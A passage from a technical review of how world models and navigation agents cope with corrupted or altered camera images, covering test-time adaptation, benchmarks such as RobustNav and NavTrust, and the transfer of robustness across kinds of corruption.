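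The ranking changed with the severity of the blur, so testing at only one severity can mislead. PhiJEPA scored highest under moderate blur, with 0.81 to iBOT's 0.75. Under strong blur, iBOT scored highest with 0.54, PhiJEPA scored 0.40, and LeJEPA, which had scored 0.86 on clean images, fell to 0.03.

### Ignoring what does not affect the outcome

Training can encourage a world model to record the background, even though the task doesn't depend on it, because the background hardly changes from one image to the next and a summary full of it is easy to predict. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network between DINOv2 and the predictor to filter out such details. This network shortens the summary of each patch from 384 numbers to 32.

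The network learns from pairs of recorded moments. Let $w$ and $w'$ be their shortened summaries, $a$ and $a'$ the actions that followed, and $T$ the predictor. One part of the training loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{bisim}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(\|w-w'\|-\gamma\,\|T(w,a)-T(w',a')\|\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The loss is small if the distance between two moments matches the distance between what happens next. Two pictures that lead to the same future should therefore have nearly the same summary, whatever is behind the objects.

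The network could also make this loss zero by giving every image the same summary. Toso and colleagues prevent this by adding a term that keeps the summaries spread out. They don't apply the term to the direction in which the summaries vary most, because in DINOv2 that direction mainly recorded the background.

The main test is PointMaze, in which a ball rolls through a maze to a goal, with 50 pairs of start and goal for each background. On the harshest colour gradient, the success rate of ordinary DINO-WM fell from 0.80 to 0.48, while that of the version with the filter stayed at 0.78. The success rate of DINO-WM trained with random backgrounds in 40 per cent of its recordings fell from 0.82 to 0.64. The filtered version improved on some new backgrounds, but by at most four episodes out of 50.

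On Push-T, Toso and colleagues trained both DINO-WM and the filtered version on only 1,000 examples. The filtered version scored lower in the normal scene (0.36 against 0.48 for DINO-WM) but higher in the altered ones. Calculated from the published losses, its average score over five alterations was about 0.33, against 0.25 for DINO-WM. With dots moving across the scene, it scored about 0.30 and DINO-WM about 0.12. The filter may have removed something useful along with the background, but the gap of 0.12 in the normal scene could also be chance if each score comes from 50 episodes.

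The repair failed when the researchers trained an encoder from scratch instead of using pretrained features. Success then fell by an average of 29 per cent across the altered mazes, and by 62 per cent under a large colour change. This suggests that the loss alone can't produce the robustness. The backgrounds apparently changed only at test time, so the training pairs would never have shown the same position against two backgrounds. Much of the robustness may come from DINOv2's features and from the decision to exempt their most background-heavy direction.

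### Updating the model during the task

An agent can adjust its world model to corruption as it acts, instead of relying on preparation in advance. In *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), every movement produces a training example made up of the image before the movement, the movement itself and the image after it. The agent compares the summary it predicted with the summary of the new image, makes one small correction to the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and plans again. Each correction uses the five latest examples and takes 0.01 to 0.03 seconds. The agent returns to the original model at the end of the episode.

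On Push-T, the method gave clear gains under blur, salt-and-pepper noise and dim light. Gains were modest when the block or the fixed marker was changed to red, probably because the model told the two apart by colour. Correcting only the predictor worked less well for visual changes, since the mismatch starts in the encoder. The method also helped with non-visual changes. It nearly doubled the success rate with blocks of unfamiliar shapes, and one version raised the rate in unfamiliar mazes from 53.3 to 78.7 per cent.

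However, this correction can't detect an encoder error that stays the same from one image to the next, because it compares the prediction with the encoder's summary of the next image, which is also damaged. In the example of the block on a line, a steady error of 3 makes the encoder read 5 before a push of 5 and 10 after it. The prediction matches the second reading, so there is nothing to correct, even though the block is in the wrong place. This kind of updating can still help the predictor handle damaged summaries.

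*Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* identifies another weakness. The agent learns only from movements it actually makes. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a push from the left will not move the block. The planner will never choose that push, so the agent will never get the example that would correct the model. The paper's method, OpTTA, adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha_k\,\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}$$

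The first term is the same prediction error as in AdaJEPA. The second is the average distance to the goal over the candidate plans from the last round of the search. A planner normally reduces this distance by changing the actions, but this update keeps the actions fixed and changes the model. The candidate plans then look more likely to succeed, so the agent is more likely to try them. If a plan fails, the prediction error term shifts the model's predictions back towards what happened.

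Too much optimism would make every plan look good, so the weight $\alpha_k$ starts at zero and increases. By the 15th of 30 planning rounds, the second term affects the predictor about 70 per cent as strongly as the first.

The experiments use seven visual corruptions: blur, salt-and-pepper noise, darkening, a sideways or vertical shift of the image, and changes in gamma (the brightness of the mid-tones), hue or contrast. Other tests change the colour or shape of objects, or the physics. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the unchanged model.

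| Test | AdaJEPA's update | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 settings, predictor updated | +6.9 | +13.5 |
| Average of 7 settings, encoder updated too | +7.5 | +13.5 |
| Push-T with recoloured objects, predictor updated | +2.7 | +17.1 |
| Push-T with visual corruptions, DINO-WM | +11.8 | +13.4 |
| TwoRoom with visual corruptions | worse | worse |

OpTTA did better than AdaJEPA's update in 14 of the 15 settings. The advantage was small for DINO-WM, which the researchers tested at only one severity and with three random seeds. Updating during the task is not a safe default, because in TwoRoom, a navigation task, both methods did worse under visual corruption than a model that was never updated.

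The averages overstate how much the updates help with corrupted images, because they also cover changes to objects and physics. AdaJEPA's update also helped in the normal Push-T scene, adding 0.7 to 14.8 points depending on the model and on which parts it adjusted. Some of the gain under corruption is presumably this general improvement, so subtracting the gain on clean images would give a fairer estimate of the added robustness.

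The researchers chose the severities separately for each trained model, based on how the unchanged version performed. Neither update method influenced the choice, so the comparison between the two is fair. But the blur may be stronger for one world model than for another, so the results can't show which of the three performs best on blurred images.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Even on normal images, DINO-WM's scores on Push-T differ greatly between these papers. All the figures below are for this setting and use the cross-entropy method.

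| Study | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues | Start and goal from expert recordings | 92% |
| Wang and colleagues | Held-out recordings, new plan after every five movements | 86.7% |
| Yamada and Tsai | Larger DINOv2 encoder, shorter training, a single plan | 67% |
| Toso and colleagues | 1,000 training examples | 48% |
| Maes and colleagues | Start and goal from random movements | 20% |

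A method that reaches 65 per cent with damaged images could therefore be far better or far worse than one that reaches 80 per cent in another paper. Replanning also has a large effect, because an agent that looks again 30 times can recover from a bad first image, unlike one that makes a single plan. The robot arm that followed an expert's intermediate pictures had an easier task than either of these agents.

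Ranking the methods properly would require testing them all with the same damaged images, goals, training data and number of plans. The software of Maes and colleagues makes part of this practical. It has 11 ready-made ways to alter images, such as blur, salt-and-pepper noise and moving patches, and can apply them to any of its simulated tasks without changing the simulator.

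## Navigation in unseen buildings and altered scenes

A navigation agent's view changes with every step, whereas an agent that pushes a block under a fixed camera sees much the same picture throughout a task. In a new building, the walls, furniture and routes are also unfamiliar. Some researchers test navigation agents in buildings held out of training and also corrupt the camera images, so the agent faces both shifts at once. Others return the agent to the building where it trained and change one visible property, such as the paint, while the walls and the goal stay in place.

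### RobustNav: new apartments and a damaged camera

In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained agents in 60 simulated apartments and tested them in 15 others, with about 1,100 episodes per task. In one task, the agent must reach a given point, and a sensor always reports the distance and direction to it. In the other, it must find a named kind of object, such as a television or a mug, without that sensor. Both tasks also require the agent to stop deliberately when it arrives. The table gives success rates in the new apartments, using the highest severity for corruptions that have levels. The depth images were never corrupted.

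| Colour images | Point, colour only | Point, colour and depth | Object, colour only | Object, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 99.4% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 95.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |
| Out of focus | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
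| Field of view halved | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Spatter on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |

The clean scores also come from new apartments, so the drops below them are due to the corrupted camera. In the point task, the clean score is nearly perfect, so the new rooms alone can have done little harm. The design can't show whether a corrupted camera does more harm in an unfamiliar apartment than in a familiar one, where the agent might rely on memory. Testing that would require corrupted images in the training apartments.

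The corruptions that are worst for a classifier are not always the worst for an agent. The agents' image encoder came from an ImageNet classifier that correctly named 69.8 per cent of clean photographs, 19.7 per cent of those with spatter and 7.8 per cent of those with speckle noise. But spatter reduced the point-seeking agent's successes by about twice as much as speckle noise did. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing the noise level by a classifier's accuracy, as Schäfers and colleagues did.

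Agents succeeded less often on longer routes. With spatter on the lens, the agent that had only colour images reached 75 per cent of the nearest goals, 19 per cent of those at a middle distance and 10 per cent of the farthest. Agents looking for objects also sometimes failed to stop when the object was in range. When the simulator ended the episode for them at that point, success rose by about 7 percentage points with clean images and 14 with a combination of defocus and drifting movement, so some of the agents that failed had found the object but not recognised it.

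Each of these agents uses a single network with a memory to turn images into movements, without a separate planner. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested Occupancy Anticipation, an agent that builds a map and plans a path across it. With colour images alone, in a different set of buildings, its success fell from 88.9 per cent to 63.3 in low light and 47.5 with spatter, and its average episode grew from 241 steps to 728. With a clean depth camera, the corresponding success rates were 92.5, 91.9 and 94.8 per cent. A planner did not prevent large losses when the agent had only a colour camera, while clean depth images nearly removed the losses with or without a planner. Depth helped less under the noisier conditions of a 2020 competition, where spatter reduced the success of a version with depth from 65.9 to 41.6 per cent.

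Attempts to make the agent more robust had mixed results. Training with randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images raised the point-seeking agent's success from 42.5 to 71.7 per cent when the field of view was halved, but lowered it from 33.6 to 23.9 per cent when the images were spattered. Continuing the training in the corrupted apartments, with rewards, raised success with spatter to 91.8 per cent after about 166,000 steps. The spattered images must therefore have contained most of the information the agent needed, which the original agent had not learned to use.

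Recent work such as *SpikingNav* (2026) still uses *RobustNav*'s seven visual corruptions. Other work repairs the agent's input without changing the agent. *FlowDec* (2026) does this for agents that follow written instructions. It accounts for how successive frames fit together, because cleaning each frame separately can make the scene appear to change from one moment to the next.

### NavTrust: damaged depth images as well

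Depth cameras can fail as well as colour cameras. In *NavTrust*, Jiang and colleagues applied eight kinds of corruption to colour images and four to depth images, in buildings from the held-out parts of standard datasets. They tested seven methods: three that follow written instructions (ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid) and four that look for a named object (L3MVN, VLFM, WMNav and PSL). Some of the seven need no training in buildings, so every building is new to them and using held-out buildings makes little difference.

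ETPNav, L3MVN, VLFM and WMNav keep some form of map, choose a place to go next and use a depth camera. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL choose their movements from colour images alone.

When the colour images were damaged, the agents with maps generally did better. On average, VLFM kept 94 per cent of its success rate on clean images, compared with 64 per cent for Uni-NaVid and 62 per cent for NaVid. When whole frames randomly went black, L3MVN lost nothing and ETPNav lost about 15 points, while the three agents without depth lost between 22 and 27. Agents that still reached the goal usually took longer routes.

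Damaged depth images reversed the picture for two of the four agents with maps.

| Agent | Clean | Random depth noise | False echoes in the depth image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 27% |

VLFM, the most robust of the seven to damaged colour images, never reached its goal with noisy depth images. Jiang and colleagues attribute such failures to distorted maps. A false depth reading can put an obstacle on open floor, and if the map keeps that obstacle even after the next reading is correct, false obstacles will accumulate until the planner can't find a path. Rounding the depth values was much less harmful, perhaps because it shifts every surface slightly without adding new ones. L3MVN scored 51 per cent with rounded values and VLFM 49.

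The paper attributes WMNav's better result to its using depth only to work out where things are, while its vision-language model makes the decisions from a colour panorama. The paper's account of ETPNav is less convincing. ETPNav lost only 3 points to the noise that stopped VLFM completely, yet the paper says it depends heavily on depth because it proposes its next waypoints from depth images alone. Missing depth readings reduced its success more, to 37 per cent.

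In *NavTrust*, the agents that plan on a map score better with damaged colour images, but all of them have a depth camera and none of the other agents do, so the results can't separate the effect of the planner from that of the camera. *RobustNav* included agents with only one of the two, and there the better scores came from the depth camera. A separate planner does change where an agent is vulnerable, because a map built from depth images fails when those images fail.

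### Four repairs and a real robot

Jiang and colleagues then tried to make ETPNav more robust by training it on corrupted images, training a copy to imitate an already robust version (distillation), or adding small correcting layers (adapters) to its image encoders. The table shows the share of its success rate on clean images that it kept. Before these changes, it kept 62 per cent with damaged depth images.

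| Method | Colour damaged | Depth damaged |
|---|---|---|
| New random damage in every training frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| One kind of damage throughout each training episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same, with stronger damage | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Training with lasting damage worked better on average than training with damage that changed in every frame. The proposed explanation is that ETPNav updates its map over a whole episode, and constantly changing noise makes those updates unstable. But some results went sharply the other way. With lasting damage, success under random depth noise rose from 33 to 59 per cent, but success with missing depth readings fell from 51 to 25 per cent. Adapters were the best remedy for depth corruption but did very badly on colour corruption, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a poor match with the colour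 encoder.

The agent trained on the same kinds of corruption used in the test, so these scores measure how well it handles faults it was prepared for. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had asked researchers not to train on the *RobustNav* corruptions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich had made the same request for ImageNet-C. The fourth repair uses a language model to rewrite confusing instructions before the agent receives them.

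Finally, they ran ETPNav and Uni-NaVid on a wheeled robot in a laboratory. Both reached the goal in 25 steps with clean images. Uni-NaVid failed when the images were noisy and dimly lit, and also when some frames went black. ETPNav reached the goal in 50 steps in the first condition and 52 in the second, and training it on corrupted images reduced these counts to 42 and 46. The results agree with the simulations, but one room and one step count per condition are too little to measure the effects reliably.

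### A familiar house with one thing changed

If an agent fails in an unfamiliar apartment with a dirty lens, it is hard to tell whether the apartment or the lens caused the failure. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) instead trained each agent in a single simulated house and tested it in copies of that house whose appearance they had altered.

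The researchers used five houses, each with between 128 and 681 reachable floor positions. Each house has one goal in a fixed place: a bed in three of them, a fridge in one and a television in one. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn, or tilt its camera. It succeeds if, within 200 steps, the goal is in view and no more than 1.5 metres away. The researchers kept a fifth of the floor positions out of training and drew 25 starting poses from them, which they reused in every version of the house.

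Six things could change: the surfaces of the walls, floors and ceilings; the lighting; the sky; the goal object; the other objects; and the clutter, meaning a few small items added to existing furniture. Objects were replaced with a different model of the same type, such as another bed. After each change, the researchers checked in the simulator that the agent could reach exactly the same floor positions, that every starting pose was still reachable and that the number of goal objects had not changed. For every house in the main tests, they repeated these checks on three separate loads of the simulator.

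They trained eight types of agent, with five random seeds in each house, making 200 agents in total. Five of the types use PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error without planning. One of these learns from plain images, one from randomly recoloured images, and three through fixed, pretrained image encoders (I-JEPA, MAE and DINOv2). The other three types learn a world model. DreamerV3 acts from a learned policy, while the two versions of TD-MPC2 search over possible movements before each step.

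Averaged over the eight types, success was 0.94 both in the unaltered house and with clutter. It was 0.92 with new lighting, 0.90 with other objects replaced, 0.89 with a new sky and 0.86 with a new goal object. New surfaces reduced it to 0.66. The next table gives the results by type.

| Agent | Training house | New goal object | New surfaces | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
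| PPO, recoloured training images | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| PPO with I-JEPA | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| PPO with MAE | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Five of DreamerV3's 25 runs never learned the original house. Only the last column includes them, so DreamerV3's drop there is somewhat smaller than it looks.

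The effect of new surfaces varied a lot between houses. Average success fell from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another. Each house was repainted only once, so it is unclear whether the second house was unusually hard or its new paint unusually confusing. There is stronger evidence that new surfaces lowered success more than any other single change. When any one of the five houses is left out, new surfaces still lowered success by at least 21 points on average, and no other single change lowered it by more than 10.

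Recolouring the training images helped less as training went on. When the objects, surfaces, lighting and sky were all changed, recolouring gave PPO a 20-point advantage after 150,000 training steps but only a 6-point advantage after 300,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A different bed

PPO's failure with a new goal object is striking because so little of the image changes. To measure the overall change in an image, Srivastava and colleagues compared the pixel values seen from the 25 starting poses before and after. Each colour channel of a pixel has a value, or grey level, from 0 to 255. Let $F_A(v)$ be the share of pixels in the original house with a value of $v$ or less, and $F_B(v)$ the same share in the altered house. The distance between the two is

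$$W_1=\sum_{v=0}^{254}\big|F_A(v)-F_B(v)\big|$$

The distance is 5 if every pixel becomes 5 levels brighter, but only 1 if a bed that fills 2 per cent of the view becomes 50 levels brighter.

Replacing the goal object in four of the five houses changed the colours by about one grey level, yet PPO's success fell from 0.94 to 0.58. The fifth house had no suitable replacement for its goal. New lighting in the same four houses changed the colours by about five levels, and PPO's success was 0.95. The contrast was clearest in one of the houses with a bed, where the new bed lowered PPO's success by 41 points and new paint lowered it by 14, although the paint changed the colours by 58 to 81 levels.

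PPO's drop is unlikely to have happened because the new objects' shapes made the goal harder to reach. Replacing the fridge in one house changed the distance to the goal by up to 49 centimetres, the most in any house, but TD-MPC2 stayed at 0.99. PPO fell from 0.94 to 0.33, apparently because it had learned to recognise only the original fridge.

The size of a change in the image is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. Across all the alterations, larger colour shifts went with larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that the two rankings agreed exactly), but this was mostly because repainting produced both. The correlation was 0.37 among changes that left the surfaces alone and 0.11 among those that included a repaint. For the robot arm that opened drawers, the stability of an encoder's summary was also a poor guide to harm.

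### When several changes come together

Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether the losses from separate changes add up to the loss from the full alteration. For PPO, the losses from the five component changes (counting all the objects as one change) sum to 0.94, which would leave no successes, but the actual loss was 0.64. For TD-MPC2, the sum was 0.34, less than the actual loss of 0.45.

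If the causes of failure are independent, the shares of success kept should multiply, rather than the losses adding up, because an episode can fail only once. Suppose new paint makes an agent fail half of its episodes, and a new sky, for unrelated reasons, also makes it fail half. Together they should leave a quarter of the successes, whereas adding the losses would leave none. The published averages imply that PPO keeps about 0.63 of its success with new surfaces, 0.60 with new objects, 0.80 with a new sky, and 0.99 each with new lighting and with clutter. Multiplying these by its starting success of 0.94 gives 0.27, close to the actual figure of about 0.3, so PPO's result needs no special explanation.

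TD-MPC2's actual success rate was about 0.54, lower than the 0.68 or so that the same calculation predicts. The clearest case is the house with the television, where no single change took its success rate below 0.86, but all of them together took it to about 0.3. Perhaps TD-MPC2 could use either the furniture or the walls to find its way, and failed only when both looked unfamiliar. Results from a few houses vary too much to establish this, but testing one change at a time would have missed the failure.

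Fei and colleagues, in their work on robot arms, define a measure that amounts to the same comparison. Let $D_i$ be 1 if a trial includes change $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let a bar stand for the average over the successful trials. Their measure is the covariance of two changes among those trials:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\overline{D_i D_j}-\overline{D_i}\cdot\overline{D_j}$$

$\Delta_{ij}$ is zero if the experimenter applies the two changes independently and the shares of success multiply. A negative value means the two changes together do more harm than expected from their separate effects.

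In *RobustNav*, combined corruptions seem to lower success roughly as much as their separate effects predict. The point-seeking agent had a success rate of 67.4 per cent with speckle noise and 94.7 per cent with random errors in its movements. If each corruption removed the same share of successes in combination as it did alone, the agent would succeed 64.6 per cent of the time with both. It succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time. With defocus in place of speckle noise, it did slightly better than predicted.

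A low score with several changes applied at once does not by itself show that the changes make each other worse. In *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), a benchmark for robot arms, one model's success rate was 6.4 per cent with every change applied, 28.1 points lower than with none. The paper infers from this that the changes compound to some extent, but many independent losses could produce the same score. Single changes are still useful for finding out what an agent is sensitive to, so *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) recommends testing them alongside combinations.

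The order in which researchers add the changes also affects how much of the drop they attribute to each one. Srivastava and colleagues built up the full alteration in two orders. PPO lost 35 points when new surfaces were the only change but 15 when they were added last, because by then it was already failing more than half of its episodes.

### Whether planning made the difference

TD-MPC2 with DINOv2, a planning agent, performed best under the full alteration, scoring 0.83 against 0.66 for PPO with the same encoder. Srivastava and colleagues warn against attributing this 17-point gap to planning. The two agents learn by different algorithms, and PPO trains a far smaller network on top of the encoder, with about 0.2 million parameters against roughly 5 million in the standard TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2's search covers only three movements, or 75 centimetres at most, and relies on a learned estimate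 of what follows, so most of what the agent has learned about the route must be in that estimate.

The statistical evidence for the gap is also mixed. When surfaces, lighting and sky were changed, the gap was significant in a set of seven comparisons that the researchers chose after seeing this agent's results. When the objects were changed as well, it was not significant after the researchers corrected for all 28 possible pairs of agent types.

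There is stronger evidence that the encoder matters. DINOv2 improved both PPO and TD-MPC2, and it improved PPO more than any other encoder did. But the two versions of TD-MPC2 also differ in their input, since plain TD-MPC2 receives three small images at a time and the DINOv2 version receives features from one larger image. Only two pairs of agents in the study differ in a single respect: PPO with and without recoloured training images, and PPO with I-JEPA and with MAE. One could isolate the effect of planning by switching off search in a trained TD-MPC2, so that it acts directly from its learned policy.

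Because each house has one fixed goal, an agent can also partly memorise where the bed is and use the walls and floors as landmarks on the way. New paint then removes information that the agent was using sensibly, so the fall from 0.94 to 0.66 reflects both this loss and confusion over details that should not matter. Moving the goal between episodes would make a memorised location useless. A reference agent without a camera, trained in the same houses, would show how well an agent can navigate from memory alone.

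The test is also lenient because the agent doesn't have to announce that it has arrived, which was a large part of the difficulty in *RobustNav*. Every agent returns to the house it trained in, so the scores don't measure how it would do in another. *SceneBloom* (2026) tests that separately, with undamaged images. It trains the part of a map-building agent that decides where to search, then runs 1,000 episodes in 36 scanned real homes. Agents trained in its computer-generated houses did better there than agents trained in scans of real ones, whether they trained in 40, 80 or 120 houses. The choice of training houses can therefore affect success in a new building even when the camera works normally.

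## What corruption results show about generalisation

On FlowerGrid, the version of PBP-HSVI that discards uncertain readings did far better than an agent with no camera, whatever share of its images was partly noisy. Schäfers and colleagues tested it with one kind of noise, drew new noise at every step, kept the same 25 species and the same grid, and gave the planner the frequency of noise. The result doesn't show that the agent generalises beyond these conditions. That would take several separate tests, because an agent can pass one and fail another.

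How much the untested conditions matter depends on how common and how costly they are. If a share $\varepsilon$ of future trips falls outside the tested conditions, the average return is

$$V=(1-\varepsilon)\,V_{\text{tested}}+\varepsilon\,V_{\text{other}}$$

and the test estimates only $V_{\text{tested}}$. At the junction, PBP-HSVI had an average return of −3.57 on clean images. Suppose that in some untested kind of weather it ran a red light on every trip, with a return of about −86. If that weather came on one trip in 20, the overall average would be about −7.7, more than twice as bad as the test suggested.

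| Step beyond the tested noise | Why it can fail | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Another severity | Performance can collapse past some point | Returns at several fixed severities, weighted by how often each occurs in use |
| Another corruption | The network may have learned to handle one pattern of damage | Corruptions that nobody used for training or for choosing settings |
| Lasting damage | Repeated errors look like independent evidence | The same smear or fog for a whole episode, compared with fresh damage at the same average rate |
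| Natural changes | Weather, places and cameras change many things at once | Unaltered photographs from places and seasons absent from training |
| New classes | The planner has no state for what the camera sees | Held-out classes, and a score for noticing that no known class fits |
| New tasks | The planner's model of the world may be wrong | New layouts and goals, first with clean images and then with damaged ones |

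### Another severity

Changing only how often images are severely damaged can reverse the ranking of two networks. *RobustCLEVR* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2023) tested six networks that learn without labels to divide a picture into separate objects. The pictures are computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and the score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the regions a network finds overlap with the true objects.

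Corruption tests usually apply each type of damage separately. Drenkow and Unberath also linked several types in a chain, so that the severity of each depended on the severity of the one before. Real cameras behave similarly, since low light leads to longer exposures, which blur moving objects. The researchers ran the chain once with every severity equally likely and once with mostly mild damage and a few severe cases.

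On clean pictures, the network SPAIR scored 73 and the network GNM scored 61. After the first three corruptions in Drenkow and Unberath's chain (cloud, blur and a change in brightness), SPAIR still led by 58.7 to 55.5 when most of the damage was mild. When all severities were equally likely, GNM led by 53.3 to 46.8. The margins of error were about one point or less. Drenkow and Unberath don't claim that their chain matches any real camera, but the reversal doesn't depend on that. A designer choosing between these networks would therefore need to know how often severe damage occurs where the system will work.

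### From one kind of noise to another

An agent that handles salt-and-pepper noise may not handle other kinds of random noise, even though they look much alike to a person. The best-known evidence is in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, for which Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as cars, dogs and chairs. They gave each network its own type of distortion during training. The networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on, but did extremely badly on others.

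A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance, about 6 per cent, on images with uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. Training on uniform noise didn't make a network robust to salt-and-pepper noise either. But the two conditions differed in more than the noise, because the researchers converted the uniform-noise images to grey and cut their contrast to 30 per cent before adding the noise. The lower contrast may have caused some of the failure.

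Geirhos and colleagues also compared people with three standard networks trained only on ordinary photographs, using 12 distortions and almost 83,000 human judgements. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and were still more accurate on most of the distortions, often by a wide margin. They had presumably never seen many of these distortions before, so human vision, at least, can perform well on unfamiliar ones.

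The networks' mistakes were also systematic. Under strong uniform noise, one network called nearly every picture a bottle. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) had found the same bias towards a few categories in all three networks it tested, and suggested that the networks treat noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. Such errors are especially bad for a belief-based planner, because each new observation strengthens the same false belief.

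Visual Tree Search did better than these results would suggest when black squares replaced the noise it had trained on. But it needed many more steps. Its perception may have transferred rather poorly, and its planner may have compensated by gathering more images, which a classifier judging a single photograph can't do.

Testing more corruptions helps, but no list can be complete. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* calls the number of possible distortions "literally unlimited". *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) says that measuring robustness to every possible corruption is an ill-posed problem, which is why researchers rely on standard sets. A sample of corruptions can still be informative if the agent's designers had no chance to prepare for it, so results on five corruptions they never saw are better evidence of transfer than results on 15 they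 used to tune the agent.

### Training on the damage itself

If robustness to one corruption doesn't carry over to another, designers could train on the corruptions they expect. This often works, as it did for the map-building navigation agent ETPNav, but Drenkow and Unberath found that it isn't guaranteed to work.

They trained each of their six networks twice, once on 50,000 clean scenes and once on 50,000 scenes in which each type of corruption had a 1 per cent chance of appearing, or about 500 examples of each type. They then tested both versions on corruptions drawn in the same way as in training. The table gives overlap scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the networks.

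| Network | Training scenes | Clean | Blur | Changed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IODINE | Clean only | 0.647 | 0.627 | 0.275 |
| IODINE | Some corrupted | 0.288 | 0.274 | 0.290 |
| GNM | Clean only | 0.550 | 0.466 | 0.493 |
| GNM | Some corrupted | 0.543 | 0.456 | 0.367 |
| SPAIR | Clean only | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.290 |
| SPAIR | Some corrupted | 0.708 | 0.682 | 0.624 |
| SPACE | Clean only | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
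| SPACE | Some corrupted | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.617 |

Drenkow and Unberath conclude that training on corrupted scenes generally made the networks less robust, with SPACE as the exception. But they ran each version only once, so luck in training could explain the biggest differences in both directions. IODINE lost more than half its score on blurred scenes, but it lost just as much on clean ones, so its training went worse overall. The clean-only version of SPACE scored 0.123 in every condition, although the same design reached 0.51 on clean scenes in the paper's other experiments, so that run almost certainly failed.

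The results for GNM and SPAIR are more informative, because their clean scores hardly changed. When brightness was changed, training with some corrupted scenes lowered GNM's score by about a quarter and more than doubled SPAIR's. This training seems to have harmed one network and helped the other, so a designer can't assume it will help.

Drenkow and Unberath suggest that this happens because these networks learn partly by reproducing the images they receive. Training on blurred or darkened images would then reward a network for reproducing the damage, which doesn't help it find the objects. The robot-arm study made a similar argument about video encoders that learn by reconstructing pixels. Drenkow and Unberath also point out that their result contradicts earlier findings on ordinary classifiers, which improved greatly when training made heavy use of altered images. Five hundred altered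 examples among 50,000 may be too few to produce similar gains.

### From synthetic damage to natural changes

A program that adds fog to a photograph doesn't change the road, the camera or the time of day, whereas real fog comes with different light, traffic and road surfaces. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to natural ones in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 types of corruption. The natural ones used only unaltered images, such as the new ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, household objects in unusual settings, and neighbouring frames of video.

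A better classifier usually does better on every test set, and this can look like robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ through the scores of 78 ordinary classifiers, which predicts a classifier's accuracy on the changed images from its accuracy on the standard ones. They define effective robustness as the amount by which a classifier beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

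Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard images and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed ones. Suppose one classifier falls from 80 to 75 per cent and another from 90 to 76. If ordinary classifiers with the same standard scores usually fall to 70 and 80 per cent respectively, the first has an effective robustness of 5 points and the second of −4, even though the second is more accurate on the changed images.

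Most methods for improving robustness gave little or no robustness to natural changes in images. Robustness to synthetic damage was at most a weak guide to robustness to natural changes. The main exception was training on much more varied data, but the gains were small. Three of the best examples exceeded their predicted accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, while another network, trained on 300 million images, fell slightly short of its predicted accuracy.

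The video tests are the closest to what an agent's camera records. For each video, Taori and colleagues took the classifier's worst answer among about 20 neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person. Networks trained to resist attacks had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. But among networks of one standard design, those trained this way were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the two sets than the ordinary version. They lost less accuracy between frames because they had started with less. The ordinary network would have been the better choice for a planner, which needs correct readings.

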